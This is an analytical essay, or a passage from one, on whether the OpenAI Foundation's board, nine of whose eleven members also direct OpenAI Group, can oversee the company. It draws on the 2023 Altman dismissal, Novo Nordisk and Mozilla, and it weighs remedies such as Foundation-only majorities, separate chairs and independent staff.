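The memorandum does not set a date for the report. The first year after the recapitalization ran until 28 October 2026, but a report covering the full year could reasonably take several more weeks to prepare, so a short delay is weak evidence of a breach. If the company refused to publish anything, California could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the promise.

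Not for Private Gain calls for the report to describe actual conflicts between the directors' duties, and the decisions that followed. It also asks when the SSC learned of each security incident, how it responded, and how much money and how many people it has. Specific figures would let outsiders see whether the committee's resources were growing.

Paragraph 17 does not require any of this. OpenAI Group could probably comply by reporting on its research and how many people use its products, without mentioning the shared directors. The company's managers prepare the report, and its board, which consists entirely of shared directors, supervises them. The Foundation has no corresponding duty to publish an account of its oversight. Bonta's office could ask the Mission & Strategy Committee for one at their next meeting, but the memorandum would not require anyone to publish the answer.

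## Whether shared directors can oversee a company they also direct

Attorneys general and stockholders usually step in only after something has gone wrong. Until then, the Foundation's board is responsible for correcting OpenAI Group, and nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company. OpenAI's critics doubt that those nine people can provide that oversight.

### The skeptical argument

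The critics' case rests on three premises:

1. Overseeing a company requires someone who can conclude that its directors were wrong and act on that conclusion.
2. A shared director who reviews OpenAI Group for the Foundation is reviewing decisions that he or she helped to make.
3. Shared directors hold nine of the Foundation's eleven seats, so the Foundation cannot act against them without some of their own votes.

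If all three are true, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors does little to restrain the company from within. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, made this point on the day the recapitalization closed, according to Obsolete.

In a note to its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain concluded that if most Foundation directors were loyal primarily to the company, the main effect of the power to hire and fire would be to strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

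This problem can arise even when directors act in good faith. Suppose the company's directors approve a budget for monitoring AI agents because they sincerely think it is large enough. If the same people review the budget again as Foundation directors, with the same information, they will almost certainly reach the same conclusion, so the second review is unlikely to catch a mistake made in the first.

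OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft lend some support to the first premise. The nonprofit's board was originally going to decide alone when OpenAI had reached AGI, a decision that would effectively have ended the Microsoft partnership. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any such declaration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft had a lot of money at stake and evidently preferred not to rely on the board's judgment. The public, which the Foundation is supposed to represent, has no similar panel to check the judgment of the company's directors.

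A defender of the present boards could fairly answer that most oversight involves no finding against anyone. Good directors ask questions, request more data and persuade managers to wait, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models this way without any pushback. But managers take a director's questions seriously partly because the board can overrule or replace them. If everyone knows that the Foundation will never replace the company's board, that board has less reason to take the Foundation's questions seriously, at least when acting on them would be expensive.

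### Counting the votes

When all eleven Foundation directors vote, six make a majority. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two who do not also sit on the company's board, therefore need four of the nine shared directors to vote with them to pass anything, including a proposal to remove the company's board. They also need four to block a proposal, such as one to give up the Class N stock.

The most likely allies are Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, the three shared directors for whom critics list no business tie to OpenAI. They would bring the total to five. As far as outsiders know, the SSC also has five members. If the whole committee decided that the company's directors were ignoring a serious danger, it could halt a model's release on its own authority, but its members would be one vote short of replacing those directors.

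The five Foundation directors without a listed business tie are one vote short of a majority because of the July 2026 appointments. If David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined only the company's board, the Foundation would now have nine directors, and those five would be a majority that could replace the company's board by themselves. OpenAI has given no sign that it intended this effect, and it may not have noticed it.

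The number of shared directors matters most if all nine vote together, and there is some reason to think they would not always do so. Shared directors on the SSC probably supported its formal delays, and Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. The third premise is therefore weaker than the number of seats suggests, especially when the Foundation wants to remove one company director and the others would keep their seats.

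The concern about directors overseeing themselves is much stronger when the decision is whether to remove the whole board. Four people would have to vote themselves out of their seats at one of the world's most valuable companies because they had directed it badly. Directors sometimes resign after a failure, but rarely before investors, regulators or the press have forced a decision.

Directors who cannot win a vote can still influence people outside the boardroom. In November 2026, the California Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI that quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former employees. The words match the statement Christiano published two months earlier on joining the Foundation's board. A shared director could have written the same thing, but would have had to consider how it might affect the company's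 stock sale.

### Directing a company without managing it

Of the nine shared directors, only Altman manages the company. The other eight approve plans and supervise executives but do not train models or run tests. When Seligman asks on the Foundation's behalf whether engineers handled the Hugging Face incident properly, she is judging their work, not her own. On this view, the second premise fails to distinguish a company's board from its managers.

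OpenAI's staff make many decisions without the directors' approval, and the shared directors have no obvious reason to defend those decisions. For example, when engineers restarted their tests in July 2026, OpenAI's senior leaders did not know about the agents' message board, so the directors are very unlikely to have approved the restart.

The company's own board is responsible for supervising its managers. If the shared directors do that job well as company directors, they don't need to repeat it for the Foundation. The Foundation's separate role is to judge whether the company's board is doing its job, which means the shared directors are judging themselves. For the Hugging Face incident, they would have to ask whether the company's board should have known which tests ran without monitoring.

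Executives negotiate a company's largest financial commitments, but its board normally approves them. On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman described a "$1.4 trillion total financial obligation" over the next few years, mostly for data centers and chips, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Commitments of that size may affect safety more than any single launch, because a company that owes suppliers so much has to keep its revenue growing quickly. A Foundation director ought to ask whether OpenAI Group can still afford to slow down. Most of the directors who would ask this were already on OpenAI's board when the company made many of these commitments.

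### The comparison with ordinary parent companies

Ordinary parent companies also share directors with their subsidiaries, and few people object, because this puts the parent's representatives where decisions are made. OpenAI's defenders can argue that the same is true of the Foundation. If people with a legal duty to the mission already run the company's board, the Foundation has less need to find and reverse the company's mistakes afterward. Taylor made a similar claim at closing, when he called the arrangement the industry's strongest representation of "mission-focused governance" and said that the two corporations would "work in concert."

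The best argument for the overlap is probably that the realistic alternative might be a company board of technology executives and investors who had never served the charity. Those directors would owe the mission only the balancing duty, except on safety and security, and the Foundation would have to oversee them from outside, with part-time directors and no known oversight staff.

The comparison depends on the shared directors carrying the parent's priorities into the subsidiary. This is likely at an ordinary company, where the parent employs many of these directors and decides whether to promote them. OpenAI's position is close to the reverse, because the company has thousands of employees, a chief executive and almost all of the day-to-day business, while the Foundation has a small staff that mainly makes grants. Directors who spend most of their OpenAI hours on the company's problems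 may come to see the Foundation's problems from the company's point of view.

Ordinary parent companies also care little about which corporation in the group pays for something, but the Foundation has to. Not for Private Gain gives a small example. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Several other technology companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, appeared to be paying from their for-profit businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation spent charitable money on a company expense.

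The larger example is OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth about $43 billion. If the company issued new shares, all stockholders would share the cost, and the Foundation would bear between $9 billion and $10 billion of it. If the Foundation gave up its own shares, it alone would bear the full $43 billion.

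A Foundation director should refuse the second method unless the mission gained something worth the extra $33 billion or so. A company director might reasonably prefer it because it would spare the other stockholders. The proposal may never be adopted, but the charity needs someone involved in the decision who has no reason to spare those stockholders, and only two of its directors qualify.

### What a seat on the company's board adds

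The overlap helps the Foundation oversee the company because shared directors receive the company's papers, question its executives and hear its plans early. A Foundation board without this access would depend on what the company chose to tell it, and might discover a dangerous project only after its launch. But the Foundation could get the same information with fewer than nine shared directors. Kolter and Christiano observe the company's board meetings, so they can hear nearly everything its directors hear without taking responsibility for the directors' decisions. The Foundation could ask for the same access for every director who left the company's board.

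A board seat does not guarantee good information. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. That board was responsible for the entire business, with no second corporation between it and the managers.

The other defense is that the mission-only rule removes directors' divided loyalties on safety and security, where failure could do the most harm. This answers the critics' complaint about loyalty for any decision that clearly falls under the rule.

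The rule does not address the objection that shared directors review their own decisions. Directors who care only about the mission can still underestimate a risk, and they will tend to underestimate it equally on both boards. Hospitals ask a different doctor for a second opinion for the same reason, though both doctors owe the patient the same duty. The rule may also leave out many decisions that determine how safely a company can act later, such as how much it borrows and who runs it.

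One modest check would be for directors to write down the reasons for their decisions. Not For Private Gain called for the attorneys general to require records, made at the time of important decisions, showing that the SSC had considered only the mission. Shared directors would then have to explain a decision in terms of the mission before they knew how it turned out. Kolter and Christiano could challenge the explanation, and an attorney general could read it later.

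### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members voted him out: Toner, D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whom the board also removed as chair.

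The nonprofit's formal position has never been stronger than when its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The board controlled the whole business directly, owed investors no fiduciary duty, and had a majority willing to act against the chief executive. Altman still returned four days later, as The Economist's *Non-profit motives* recounts.

OpenAI's employees had no vote on the board's decision, but more than 700 of the roughly 770 put pressure on it by signing a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they would have lost the proceeds if the company had collapsed. Sutskever also signed the letter. When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept a seat. Bret Taylor became chair of a new board, which later began the move to a public benefit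 corporation, as Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* describes.

Altman's dismissal suggests that separate directors may not solve the problem. Three of the four directors who dismissed him had no job at the company, and they still lost. Replacing six shared directors with six outsiders would not stop engineers from resigning or a cloud supplier from hiring them. Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their own experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments therefore have to regulate AI. Obsolete likewise took OpenAI's scandals under nonprofit control as a sign that corporate governance can do little by itself.

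The episode does not help defenders of the overlap either. The board could not have dismissed Altman without directors from outside management, so independence was necessary, though not sufficient.

How much further the lesson extends depends on why the board lost. If any board would have lost to a united staff and a rich partner, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors may be of little use in a crisis, whoever holds it. But this board prepared badly. It gave the public almost no explanation, told Microsoft only shortly beforehand, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilize the company. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require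 his removal.

Both explanations are probably partly true. A board with its own lawyers, a documented case and a successor ready to start would have had a better chance of keeping enough of its employees. It might still have failed, since both money and loyalty gave those employees reasons to leave.

The Foundation now has to replace part of the company's board before it can replace a chief executive against that board's wishes, which gives opponents more time to organize. Employees also have more money at stake, because they own stock in a company worth about ten times as much as in 2023. But the SSC can order a limited measure, such as another month of testing, that few engineers would resign over. Kolter's account of delays without any pushback suggests that the Foundation can prevail on matters of this size. If it no longer trusted the chief executive, however, delaying one model after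 another would not solve the problem.

### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

Foundations control large companies in several northern European countries. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls Novo Nordisk, the drugmaker that sells Ozempic and Wegovy. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it has a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. It owns about 28% of the company through a holding company, Novo Holdings, but has 77% of the votes.

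In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation prevailed over Novo Nordisk's board in a dispute about the board's membership, which critics doubt the OpenAI Foundation could do with its own company. The board wanted to add some new skills while keeping most of its members, and the foundation wanted a more extensive change. On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the two had failed to agree. The board gave way, citing the foundation's majority of the votes. Seven of its twelve directors, including the chair and vice chair, left on 14 November.

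The two boards could disagree because enough of their members were different. Each had its own view of what the company needed, and both views became public. If nine of the foundation's directors had also sat on the company's board, any argument would have taken place in private, and the losing side would have voted on its own removal.

The foundation then increased the overlap when its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, also became the company's chair. He was meant to serve only two to three years, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025). He handed the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, another member of the foundation's board, as Novo Holdings announced. After one of the foundation's candidates withdrew, the foundation left the incoming company board, under Sørensen, to find further nominees, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

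The Novo foundation's chair also chairs the company, so it is a poor example for some of the critics who cite it. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, critics contrasted OpenAI with the Danish foundation and its "fully independent board." The two foundations still differ greatly, because the Danish foundation had a board that could overrule the company's and the OpenAI Foundation may not.

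Novo Nordisk (2025) reported that, at the meeting that elected him, Sørensen promised to look after all shareholders, not only the foundation. Some large investors were unconvinced. According to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the foundation's candidates, but they could not change the result. At OpenAI, outside investors worry that shared directors will favor the Foundation, while the public has the opposite worry. One person's promise to be fair to everybody will not reassure either group.

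The comparison is limited because Novo Nordisk's foundation intervened for commercial reasons. Sørensen described his first task as helping the company "regain its competitive leadership." The foundation wanted the company to compete harder, and its grants depend on the company's profits. A controlling owner has an obvious reason to replace directors who are losing it money. The OpenAI Foundation may have to replace directors who are making it rich but doing so too dangerously, and Novo's experience doesn't show whether a foundation would do that.

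### Danish guidance, research and Mozilla

Denmark has many foundations that own companies, and its Committee on Foundation Governance publishes guidance for their boards. The committee recommends that most of a foundation's directors not also be directors or managers of its subsidiary, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company, because the two boards then in effect supervise the same investments. Foundations may depart from this recommendation, but they must publicly explain why each year.

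Under this recommendation, no more than five of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors would sit on the company's board. The recommendation does not apply in the United States, and Danish foundations also answer to a public authority that specializes in supervising them. OpenAI could still adopt the requirement to explain. So far it has justified the overlap in a few phrases about fragmented governance and advancing together.

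Research on Danish companies gives the recommendation some support. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, studied more than 100 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured the "managerial distance" between each foundation and its company with several indicators, including how separate the two boards were. Companies more distant from their foundations performed better financially. The researchers attribute this to directors being able to judge a company more objectively when they are less involved in running it, somewhat as an outside owner would.

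The result fits the second premise well, but it is a correlation, and larger and more successful companies may be better able to recruit two separate boards. The study also measured financial performance, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to care about profit only as a means to the mission. Directors who are better at recognizing that a company is losing money may also be better at recognizing that it is risking other people's safety, but the study did not test this.

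A 2018 study by Thomsen and three colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often than other companies and survived longer. Such patience helps a business that needs decades to develop a drug, but leaving managers in place has drawbacks as well as benefits for an overseer of fast-moving AI research.

Mozilla is the closest American parallel to OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that develops the Firefox web browser and earns most of Mozilla's money. Mitchell Baker chaired both boards for years. In February 2025 Mozilla gave the boards different chairs, which shows that a technology nonprofit can separate the two roles without losing control of its company.

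But the Mozilla Foundation owns the whole corporation, so if the two boards disagree about money, there are no outside stockholders to sue or to complain that a chair has favored the charity. The stakes are also much lower, because a mistake by the Mozilla Corporation's directors could ruin a browser but is very unlikely to endanger the public.

### A majority of Foundation-only directors

The most direct remedy is to give Foundation-only directors a majority of the Foundation's board. They could then replace the company's board, refuse its requests and hire staff without any shared director's vote. The table compares this with smaller changes, assuming every director votes.

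| Change to the Foundation's board | Foundation-only directors | Shared directors | Majority | Shared directors' votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Recruit three Foundation-only directors | 5 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Vélez and Vince keep only their company seats | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Two shared directors leave the company's board | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Four shared directors leave the company's board | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

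Moving existing directors off the Foundation's board would change the balance faster than recruiting new ones, because each recruit also makes the board larger. If Vélez and Vince served only the company, the effect on the votes would be the same as adding three new Foundation-only directors, and the company would have two directors who could negotiate for it with the Foundation.

Choosing which directors to move is harder. Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would suit the Foundation best, since they have no listed business ties. But they are the company directors who most clearly count as independent, and OpenAI Group needs a majority of independent directors on its board and three committees made up entirely of independent directors. If all three left, the Foundation would have to find similar people for the company.

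Investors have a more fundamental objection. Fried and Reiter worry about directors who can sacrifice other people's money for a mission and answer to nobody. They warn that fully protected directors may harm both investors and the mission. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks* summarizes the argument as saying that critics have mostly feared these companies would drift toward commercial priorities, and have paid far less attention to the opposite risk. A Foundation-only majority would increase that risk, because its members would owe stockholders no balancing duty and would still choose their own successors.

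Foundation-only directors would be protected from investors, which is a real danger, but most of that danger already exists because shared directors have the same protection. Foundation-only directors would at least owe a single duty, making it easier for an attorney general to tell whether they have kept it. They would also need the company directors' cooperation to get anything done. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman without the company's support and reinstated him within days. Six part-time charity directors seem very unlikely to wreck a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without good reason, though they might well make it somewhat less profitable.

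A smaller change would get much of the benefit. With four Foundation-only directors on a board of eleven, any two shared directors who were worried could join them to form a majority, without first persuading the other five. Shared directors would still hold most of the seats, so OpenAI would keep the close coordination it says it wants.

### Separate chairs

Replacing Taylor as the Foundation's chair would require one vote and no new directors. A chair who sat only on the Foundation's board could schedule a yearly review of the company's directors and hold part of it without them.

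Kolter and Christiano are the only current candidates for a separate chair, and both have other jobs, so the Foundation might do better to recruit someone with more time. A separate chair would add friction, because two chairs could disagree about what each board needs to know, which Taylor can now decide alone.

A chair has only one vote, and the nine shared directors could elect a different chair if the reviews made them uncomfortable. The change would make it easier to raise a problem but not much easier to win a vote on it, though it would still be worth the effort.

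### Separate lawyers and staff

Two directors who need four more votes have to persuade their colleagues, and an expert report is harder for a shared director to dismiss than a part-time colleague's misgivings. The Foundation's own staff could examine test results, interview engineers and compare OpenAI's safeguards with those of its competitors. Its own lawyers could advise on whether a decision fell under the mission-only rule, or on how to replace a company director without breaking a contract.

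Staff and counsel would also address a weakness that the 2023 board exposed, the lack of a plan for replacing the company's leaders. The Foundation might one day have to replace them, so it should know in advance who could take over, what employees would need to hear and which suppliers could cut off the company's computing power. The company's lawyers and managers are poorly placed to draw up that plan because it would cover replacing some of them. Many companies keep a similar plan in case they lose a chief executive in an accident, though OpenAI's leaders might find this one insulting.

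Staff would also need someone to direct them, which is a practical reason for the Foundation to appoint the independent chief executive that Not for Private Gain proposes. A board dominated by the company's directors could still dismiss a chief executive who pressed too hard, but that person could then explain the circumstances to an attorney general. At present the board can leave the job vacant, which leaves nobody in a position to complain.

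Better staff would not help a board that did not want to be informed. They also would not help much if Lévesque is right that AI companies resolve their conflicts in favor of financial interests whatever their structure. But this remedy leaves every director in place, takes no vote from investors and costs very little by OpenAI's standards, so the shared directors have fewer defensible reasons to refuse it than to refuse any of the other remedies.

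Each of these changes would still need the votes of at least four shared directors, and neither attorney general's conditions oblige them to agree. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain suggested that the directors might find their two loyalties impossible to separate, and that one of the most important tests of the Foundation's board would be whether it could recognize this and take steps to fix it. Christiano's appointment, made seven weeks before a legal deadline, was a step in that direction, but the Foundation has no deadline for taking another.
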